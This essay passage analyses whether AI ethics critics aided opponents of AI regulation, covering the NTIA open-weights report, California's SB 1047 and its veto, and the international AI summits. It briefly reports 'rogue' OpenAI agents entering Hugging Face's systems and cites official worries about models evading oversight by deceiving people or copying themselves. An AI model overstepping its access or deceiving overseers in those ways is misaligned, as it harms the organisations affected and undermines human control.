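The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect a profound jump in AI capabilities to begin within two to ten years, and they reject the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If they are right, governments won't have decades to adapt. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason, because AI is so unusual that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone can therefore oppose restrictions on models without believing anything the ethics critics say about extinction.

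Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, after the journalist Derek Thompson suggested that the dangers of AI justified restricting what companies release. They explained that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how quickly society can strengthen its defences. It does not depend on AI spreading slowly, because an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

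This clarification creates a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies do have to adopt new tools as organisations, and according to the 2025 essay's theory, they will do so slowly. An attacker could therefore have a head start even if AI eventually favours defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying this when they warn that AI could again upset the balance between attack and defence, as computer worms did in the early years of the internet, and that many institutions are at real risk.

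They also concede that limiting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They still oppose strict limits because open models were only months behind the best closed ones, and they think a few months' delay can't justify a licensing system that governments would have to keep tightening. An existential-risk advocate could answer that a few months are valuable if a hospital uses them to repair its software. Both sides would then want the delay and the repairs, but would disagree about how much government power to accept for the delay.

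In July 2026, "rogue" OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Ticong 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). The 2026 essay came out before this, so it can't show whether Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds. The incident casts some doubt on their 2025 claim that a badly behaved system would fail in less important tasks before anyone trusted it with serious ones, since agents can do damage while a company is still testing them. But a ban on open weights would not have stopped OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for records of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, and both requests fit a policy of transparency and resilience.

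### The American inquiry into open weights

The clearest evidence that a decision-maker used the wrong-tool argument comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required a report on models with widely available weights. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

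Marginal risk was central to NTIA's reasoning. *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of its report, counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology, and greater than the risk from open models that were already available. NTIA gave the lack of "sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" as its reason for not recommending restrictions at that time.

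The NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper and quoted a separate submission in which Bommasani and others urged it to consider marginal risk. Other submissions also drew on this work. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group copied the paper's definition in *AIPGWG Mar 2024 Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named Kapoor, and SIIA (2024), a software trade group, cited both Bommasani and Kapoor. The NTIA's use is uptake in the strongest sense, because the agency cited the scholars and gave their argument as a reason for its conclusion.

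Companies and their lobbyists also recommended the idea to the agency. Meta wanted officials to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA, a software trade group, made similar requests. GitHub, which hosts software code, wrote that the available evidence on marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". That statement is faithful to the paper. Databricks, a data company, went further, claiming that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", even for the most capable ones. The paper does not support that claim, since its co-authors said their method could not weigh benefits against risks and that the economic benefits were largely undocumented.

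The paper's co-authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, writing in their own names, so some of these companies had staff who helped to develop the argument. It would therefore be misleading to say that companies took it from independent critics. The argument also had support outside industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted officials to consider marginal risk, as did Public Knowledge, a consumer group, and Mozilla, which opposed SB 1047 the same year. Officials quoted no venture capital firm in the passage where they listed supporters of the idea.

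Opponents of restrictions also had other arguments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared open models with encryption, which the US government had once tried to control, and warned that limits would not work and would slow innovation. The Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) relied on free-market principles. Officials might have reached the same conclusion from those submissions alone, so there is much better evidence that the paper affected their reasoning than that it changed the outcome.

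The agency's conclusion was not a victory for people who want no rules. Its officials recommended supporting research, monitoring the risks and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures for open and closed models. They did not rule out restricting weights later. They also admitted that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after a model's release. *Public Safety*, another chapter of NTIA's report, called for more research on how much open models add to the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Waiting for evidence is sensible for most products, but it is riskier for open models because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

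### Deliberate help and its side effects

Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors deliberately helped the opponents of weight restrictions. When Kapoor and colleagues announced their paper, they presented it as a contribution to the agency's inquiry, and Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024) repeated its argument. They wanted officials to demand better evidence before restricting open models, and officials did. Calling this help inadvertent would treat an openly stated policy position as a mistake. Critics of that position would need to show that restrictions would work, or that open models add more danger than the paper found.

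Critics who deliberately help opponents of regulation on one policy can help them unintentionally on another. "Normal technology" is a convenient phrase for an official who wants no new AI laws, although the people who coined it compare AI with electricity, which governments regulate heavily. A reviewer of the essay on the legal site Jotwell predicted that people would misinterpret the phrase, and noted that the argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan advised policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion," but a minister could follow only the second half of that advice.

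The American government has done something similar. A company that publishes its model weights benefits as soon as officials decide not to restrict them, but resilience requires Congress to pass laws and spend money. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that there had been no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support. They blamed the federal government's difficulty in carrying out ordinary policy. An opponent of all AI rules could therefore be content with the lack of limits on models, while the people who defend hospitals and power grids were still waiting for the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted.

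## California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the closest test of the charge that ethics critics helped the opponents of AI regulation. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, which would have limited frontier models. The decision then fell to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it and gave his reasons in writing. Some of the politicians who lobbied him cited sources in footnotes, so anyone can check which scholars they relied on.

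### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced the full text in February 2024. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed a version that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, as well as costly modifications of those models. The committee knew of no existing model that large.

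Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harm on that scale from a model that acted on its own in a way that would be a serious crime for a person. Outside audits would have become compulsory in 2028, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and given legal protection to employees who told the authorities about violations.

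In August Wiener weakened the bill to soften the industry's opposition. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* lists the changes. The amendments dropped a planned regulatory agency and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only if a catastrophe had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic had asked for most of this. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the amended bill in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979, so his decision was effectively final.

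### Who cited the critics

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, urged Wiener and his colleagues to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she made the distraction argument plainly. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks", and named misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She did not explain why leaving out some harms was a reason for a bill to fail.

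Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Her footnote cites the paper on marginal risk by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, which doesn't fit the claim well because it is only about open models, while the bill covered both open and closed ones. The bill also applied only to models larger than any then known, so nobody could yet have had evidence of harm from them.

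She drew on the same work indirectly by citing NTIA's July report. In that case she represented her source fairly and mentioned that the agency wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, asked Newsom in a letter on 15 August to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes a sentence from the letter that nearly matches Lofgren's but adds "extreme misuse scenarios" to the hypothetical risks, so they took the wording from her. Lofgren's wording has no obvious source among the critics. Emily Bender had contrasted "imaginary scenarios" with "real-world risks" before Lofgren's committee in 2023, and Lofgren wrote of "real-world AI risks", but the phrase is too common to show borrowing.

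The eight Democrats prominently cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. Li had written in Fortune that the bill would devastate open-source AI. Li was not an AI ethics critic, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed her start-up.

The bill's opponents drew on the ethics critics most clearly four days later, when Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly and sent Newsom a copy. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) mentioned that the science committee had held fifteen hearings on AI risks since 2019. They added in a footnote that testimony at one of them "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047", naming Bender as the witness. In another footnote, they cited a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence that people in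 AI safety disagree about their field's scope and definitions.

Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, did call talk of "fantastical, malevolent, autonomous thinking machines" a deflection and a distraction. But she was addressing Congress four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and she did not mention California. Most of the bill's critical harms involve people using AI to build weapons or attack power grids. Only the clause on models that commit crimes by themselves resembles the scenario she dismissed.

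Her recommendations support one of the bill's main ideas. She asked Congress to require transparency about training data and to give people recourse against automated decisions. She also wanted it always to be clear which person or company is accountable for harm caused by a system's output. Lofgren's first letter had complained that the bill would make developers liable when other people misused their models, but the witness cited in the footnote was asking for more accountability. Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired that hearing, introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026, so Bender's testimony did not turn everyone who heard it against special rules for the largest models.

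Lofgren and Eshoo also used versions of the other shared arguments, but they credited none of them to an ethics critic. They feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would influence the regulators to protect their own power. They cited a statistical study to dismiss claims that language models suddenly acquire new abilities. To prevent attacks with biological and other weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

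Andrew Ng, the technical sceptic, did credit two scholars in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, where he wrote that safety is a property of applications and not of models, "as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have pointed out". He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and said the law should deal with the blender and the bomb. Ng had already been telling regulators to concentrate on applications, so he was citing the two scholars in support of a position he already held. His comparison assumes that a model adds no more to an attacker's abilities than a motor does, and the bill required developers to test how much a model adds.

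Business lobbyists in turn cited Lofgren. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce referred to her letter in a footnote to its own letter to Newsom. Lobbyists could now show that the objections were respectable without quoting a professor, because a senior Democrat from Silicon Valley had made them on congressional letterhead.

### How the bill's supporters answered

Wiener replied to Lofgren on 11 August with his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which he denied that the bill was about existential risk. He wrote that, whatever people thought about "Terminator" scenarios, he was concerned with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. After the veto, he told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms.

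This was a good answer to the word "existential", but the bill's origins made it less convincing. One of the three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Assembly committee's analysis twice quoted a warning about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". Opponents therefore had a real basis for connecting the bill to extinction. Still, the bill's definition of harm required far less than extinction, and someone who thought extinction impossible could have supported the bill because of cyberattacks alone.

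Wiener replied to the distraction argument by saying that Lofgren had misunderstood how California's legislature works. Congress often combines many proposals on a subject into one large package, but California's legislators consider them one at a time and do not expect any single bill to solve a whole problem. He listed nine other AI bills from that session, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. About 30 AI bills were still pending. If Lofgren had expected a package, SB 1047's omission of discrimination would have looked like neglect, but a separate bill covered discrimination. Wiener added that many of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those other bills.

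Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for "safe and equitable AI", co-sponsored the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi, the group's vice-president for political affairs, told the House Democrats that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct progress in a state. Sneha Revanur, the group's founder, told Lovely that people should reject the "false choice" between short-term and long-term risks, since both sides were up against the same companies. Lovely could think of only one way the bill might hurt efforts against present harms, by using up political capital. He found that unconvincing because many of the bill's opponents spoke well of bills on immediate harms.

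### The other objections and the money behind them

Most of the campaign against SB 1047 did not depend on the ethics critics. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's complaint that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Google made a similar complaint. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security matters for the federal government. Lofgren agreed about the federal role, but Congress had passed no comparable law, and Wiener doubted it would.

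Lofgren also objected that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had already issued a detailed draft, and that waiting for perfectly clear standards would mean never passing any law. Lofgren's stronger point was that companies risked being held to rules that were still changing. The August amendments reduced that risk by limiting when the state could seek penalties. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvement but still opposed the bill.

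The most widely shared objection concerned open source. Companies that release open models feared liability for what other people did with them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that holding them liable was like saying "you should never produce the raw materials" for something dangerous. Opponents also claimed, wrongly, that developers would need a kill switch for models they had already given away. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

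Some of the other claims were false too. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) describes Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill as the most coordinated and intense. The firm said that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but under the bill's text, "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The offence in question was perjury, which, as Brookings explained, requires someone to deliberately state what they know to be untrue.

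Several opponents ridiculed the bill as science fiction. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress compared it to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Others attacked its backers. Fortune (2024) reported that when someone listed the effective altruist organisations that supported the bill, Y Combinator's chief executive replied, "EA just doing EA things". These attacks closely resemble Bender's remarks about fantasy and Gebru's about effective altruism, but investors had been making them since 2023 without citing either woman.

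In a joint letter on 27 August, industry groups and think tanks told Governor Newsom that SB 1047 was "mistargeted" because it regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The R Street Institute published the letter as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

Lovely also reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Many of the other signatories of the August letter had also taken a lot of money from technology companies. These are good reasons to doubt that Lofgren was neutral, but donations do not show why she wrote a particular sentence, and she supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers, which Anthropic had wanted to reduce. Lovely openly favoured the bill and regarded the congressional letter as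 repackaged industry talking points. If he was right, the signatories are less likely to have learned their arguments from Bender.

### What the ethics critics said about the bill

The AI Now Institute, DAIR, Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, although any of them may have commented on it on social media or in an interview. The closest AI Now came was Sarah Myers West's remark that existential-risk talk is "a play to take all the air out of the room". She was speaking generally, and Lovely published the remark in January 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill. SB 1047 does not fit her view well, because existential-risk advocates helped write the bill and the largest companies tried to stop it.

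The critics' silence doesn't mean they opposed the bill. Bender may not have known that two members of Congress had cited her. But her silence left politicians free to decide what her testimony implied about a law she hadn't discussed. A short statement that she wanted developers held accountable, whatever she thought of extinction, would have made the footnote much harder to use. It might also have committed her to a bill she considered misguided, and she didn't have to answer every politician who quoted her.

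Groups that work on present harms were more active, and several supported the bill. NAVA (2024), a voice actors' association, published a coalition letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on transparency about training data. The voice actors and their allies evidently saw no conflict between limits on frontier models and the kind of disclosure Bender had requested. Economic Security California Action, the bill's third sponsor, is a progressive non-profit that wants more people to share in AI's benefits. Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea of CalCompute. After the veto, Accountable Tech (2024), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called the decision a "massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

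Other critics thought the bill had become too weak. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the founders of the Transparency Coalition, complained that the original text had ignored training data and that the technology lobby had then turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The technology ethicist Carissa Véliz listed what the amendments had removed, including the power to sue a negligent company before a catastrophe happened. Marcus quoted her list in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, but still wanted Newsom to sign the bill. In 2026 he complained that talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse, so a person could hold that opinion and still support a bill to regulate frontier AI.

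Among organisations that wanted AI regulation, Mozilla was the main one to oppose SB 1047. It objected to the bill's effect on open source, though Surman said Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite". Lofgren and Eshoo cited a joint statement on openness that Mozilla had published in 2023. Unlike Bender, Mozilla helped the bill's opponents knowingly and with an argument about this bill in particular.

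### What Newsom gave as his reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had also criticised such a threshold, but they were arguing for defences outside the model, whereas Newsom's objection is a reason to cover more models.

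His second objection comes closest to the wrong-tool argument. The bill, he wrote, did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Ethics critics who want rules on hiring and housing software could have made the first point, but so could Ng, the R Street coalition or an official who had read the EU AI Act. The second point misdescribes the bill, because its tests were for the ability to cause mass casualties or enormous damage. A company that used a large model to summarise its meetings would not have had to test each summary.

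Newsom also demanded "empirical evidence and science", which resembles Lofgren's first letter. Both he and Lofgren wrote "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Eight consecutive words are unlikely to match by chance, so his staff may well have worked from her letter, or both offices may have copied another source. However, Newsom used the phrase to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, not to criticize the bill. Both also wrote that something was "still in its infancy", but that is a cliché. Neither phrase comes from Bender's testimony.

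Newsom mentioned innovation throughout the message. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. None of the four shared arguments is about protecting the state's industry. Two weeks earlier, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he had said, "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation." He added that he felt responsible for addressing the more extreme concerns about AI. A union leader quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) said innovation was Newsom's favourite word.

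Newsom's veto message contains little of the distraction argument and none of the hype or capture arguments. Newsom did praise the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks", including deepfakes and misinformation. But he didn't say that SB 1047 should fail because it omitted those risks, and he had little basis for accusing the legislature of neglecting them, since it had just sent him bills about them. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he expressly disagreed with people who see "no problem here to solve". He also rejected the claim that only the federal government should deal with such risks. An ethics critic who regards the catastrophe as a fantasy would have disputed much of the message.

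Newsom named no scholar in his veto message. On the same day, he announced a group of AI advisers, listing Fei-Fei Li first. If an academic influenced him, it was more likely Li than any ethics critic, and her objection to the bill concerned open source and innovation.

### How far the critics helped

All four shared arguments appear in some form in the congressional letters, so the resemblance to the ethics critics' case is easy to see. The resemblance is weaker in the veto message, which contains only part of the wrong-tool argument and a demand for evidence.

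Opponents of SB 1047 also drew on ethics critics' work in a few citations. Lofgren cited Kapoor's paper, she and Eshoo cited Bender and Raji, and Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor. The letters containing such citations went to people with power over the bill, including Newsom in one case. Opponents of frontier limits therefore did rely on ethics critics at times, but the critics' contribution was small. Without those footnotes, the letters would still have contained the objections about immature standards, open source, competition with other states and the role of Congress. On the day of the veto, Lofgren summed up her position in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She asked for a framework based on "empirical data" and a federal solution, and did not mention neglected present harms.

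It is harder to judge whether the division between ethics critics and safety advocates helped the bill's opponents. Lofgren and Eshoo treated disagreement among experts as a reason to wait. They cited Raji and Dobbe on the disputed scope of AI safety and concluded that there was no sound basis for so restrictive a law. Several prominent ethics critics also stayed out of the campaign, and their support might have weakened the charge that the bill was based on science fiction. But the bill passed both houses easily without them, with support from unions and groups concerned about present harms. The division would have done more damage if the vote in the legislature had been close. Newsom did not mention any quarrel between ethics and safety.

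There is no good evidence that the critics changed the outcome. Governor Newsom had heard from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, the Chamber of Commerce, eight members of his own party in Congress and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and he had said publicly that he wanted to protect the state's lead. The best argument that the critics did change the outcome rests on the influence of Kapoor and Narayanan. Their work helped shape NTIA's report, Lofgren relied on the report and the paper, and Newsom's veto message shares a phrase with her letter and a principle with their essay. Their ideas could plausibly have reached him this way. But showing that they decided the veto would require evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill if Lofgren had lacked those sources, and everything he said about innovation suggests that he would not have.

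### An opponent's fear of an alliance

The veto left the supporters of SB 1047 with a question about their allies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should now join a "popular front" for a much larger AI bill, one that would also deal with unions, actors, disinformation and AI ethics. Dean Ball, a policy writer who thought Newsom had been wise to veto the bill, quoted him with alarm the next day in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*

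Ball feared rules on how AI is used more than he had feared SB 1047. He argued that legislators would say they were regulating only "high-stakes" decisions, but that the term would grow to include nearly everything valuable, and businesses would have to file an assessment whenever they tried something new with a computer. He saw the beginnings of an alliance in the last weeks of the campaign, when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some of them supported the bill even though they dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe.

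He urged the safety movement not to form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He thought most of its members were optimists about technology and natural allies of people like him. He proposed that the two groups work together on smaller bills about audits, transparency and whistleblowers. SB 53, which California passed a year later, came closer to this proposal than to Wiblin's popular front.

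Ball's post is better evidence of a useful division than anything in the veto message, because Ball opposed the bill and said plainly that he wanted the two groups to stay apart. It also undermines the idea that the ethics critics were the industry's allies. Ball most hoped to avoid the laws those critics wanted, and Newsom had just made such laws more likely by complaining that SB 1047 ignored high-risk uses.

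## The international AI summits

Governments have also had to decide which AI risks to discuss with each other at four international summits, held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each host chose a theme and negotiated final texts. Catastrophic risk dominated the first summit but was absent from the final text of the fourth, so the ethics critics' complaint about Bletchley may have helped to remove it. The texts are evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but they aren't binding and don't show what any company had to do.

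### Bletchley Park and the letter against it

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted the first summit to focus on danger. Two weeks beforehand, he was urging other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government described the summit's purpose as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI".

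In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through misuse or loss of control. The declaration does not mention extinction.

The governments also called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", but they made plans only for frontier AI. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, develop policies to match, support a network of safety researchers and meet again in 2024. On present harms, they welcomed the work other bodies were already doing. The critics were therefore right that Bletchley treated present harms as secondary. But the existential-risk advocates didn't get limits on frontier AI either. The governments only encouraged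 developers to be open about how they manage dangerous capabilities, and recommended considering a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) named the main signatories in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. His group, Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

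The letter contains both the distraction argument and the capture argument. Its signatories complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, citing examples such as workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and biometric surveillance. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British government bodies were using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". If she was right, a summit about future models was convenient for the government as well as the companies.

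The signatories asked for a wide range of expertise at the summit and afterwards, and for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to AI harms. They did not ask governments to drop frontier risk, and wrote that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". But they did not name any law they wanted. Someone who saw only the sentence about speculation could take the letter as a reason to worry less about AI, though the examples that follow make it hard to read the letter that way.

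People who signed the letter could still support limits on frontier AI. In *The UK AI Summit*, Marcus said he had signed it and called it a landmark. The following year he urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which Mozilla, another signatory, opposed. TechInformed's *Tech leaders challenge UK PM Rishi Sunak ahead of AI summit* reported that technology leaders also wrote to Sunak, asking for more inclusion of small AI firms. Resentment of the largest companies was common that week among people with quite different politics.

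The organisers did let some critics in. Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, attended both days as a representative of civil society. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (AI Now Institute, 2023), she warned political leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She blamed that dominance on the surveillance business model, which had let a few firms accumulate data, computing power and capital.

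The critics' framing also reached a senior politician, but one who favoured regulation. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London. *ICYMI*, a White House release about the speech, listed the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". President Biden had just signed his executive order, which dealt with both present harms and the most powerful models. An official could therefore say that the worst harms were already here and still conclude that governments should do more about both kinds of risk.

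### Seoul added growth without dropping danger

Six months later, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement with a section on each goal. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. Growth had therefore become an official theme nine months before the Paris summit, while Biden and Sunak were still in office.

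The ministers still addressed catastrophic risk, and were more specific about it than the governments at Bletchley had been. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. A threshold restricts nobody until a law attaches a consequence to crossing it, but governments that wanted to limit frontier models would have needed one.

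The ministers' statement also gave somewhat more detail on present harms. It mentioned personal data, copyright and workers' rights, and encouraged developers to consider how much energy they use. The ministers used "inclusivity" mostly to mean sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries and vulnerable groups, rather than the seat that the British unions had wanted. Still, Seoul is a counterexample to the idea that governments can discuss catastrophe only at the expense of everything else, because its longer statement covered both catastrophe and present harms.

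### The French change of subject

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-hosted it with India. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), the final statement covered AI in the public interest, the effect on jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance. Of these topics, only trust could include the severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul.

Reporters attributed mainly economic motives to the hosts. President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic view of AI that emphasised innovation and investment as well as sustainability and inclusion, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organisers hoped to attract money to European AI and make the region a credible competitor to the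 United States and China. Macron advertised France's nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, quote him as saying, "We're in the race." He presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling innovation.

None of these remarks mentions an ethics critic or calls extinction talk a distraction. The themes do overlap with the critics' concerns, since the unions behind the 2023 letter cared about work, and Bender and Gebru had written about the environmental impact of large models in 2021. But there is no evidence that the themes came from the critics. A French president could have picked up the concern about jobs from French unions, and France already had a place in environmental diplomacy because of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The critics may have made the change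 easier by complaining in public that Bletchley was too narrow, because a host who broadened the agenda could then appear responsive rather than careless. Showing this would require a French official or document that gave the complaint as a reason.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement, according to IISD's *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI*. They promised to reduce digital divides, to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", and to protect human rights, gender equality, consumer rights and intellectual property. An ethics critic could welcome nearly all of these promises, though none was legally enforceable.

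The summit also produced the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which was to encourage uses of AI that reduce pollution and protect biodiversity, and Current AI, a public-private partnership that would support large projects in the public interest. Analysts hoped Current AI would offset the power of private companies. But the largest sum announced was for building AI. Ursula von der Leyen said a European initiative had reached €200 billion in investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", and promised to "cut red tape".

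### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the summit on 11 February 2025. He noted that an earlier summit had been named after AI safety and said his own subject was "AI opportunity" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025).

Vance made the capture argument. He told the other leaders that the people who most aggressively demand regulation are "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The signatories of the 2023 letter had expressed the same suspicion, as had Marc Andreessen in his 2023 essay, but Andreessen, like Vance, used it to argue against regulation. Vance, who had worked in venture capital, named no source. If he took the argument from anyone, it was more likely an investor than the TUC.

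Vance and the critics also wanted opposite things from the law. Kak had traced large companies' power to their collection of personal data. Vance complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law restricting such collection, burdens small firms with "endless legal compliance costs". That complaint has some merit, for the same reason as Deborah Raji's objection to licences, but he was using suspicion of large companies to attack a law that limits what they may do with people's data. He also criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

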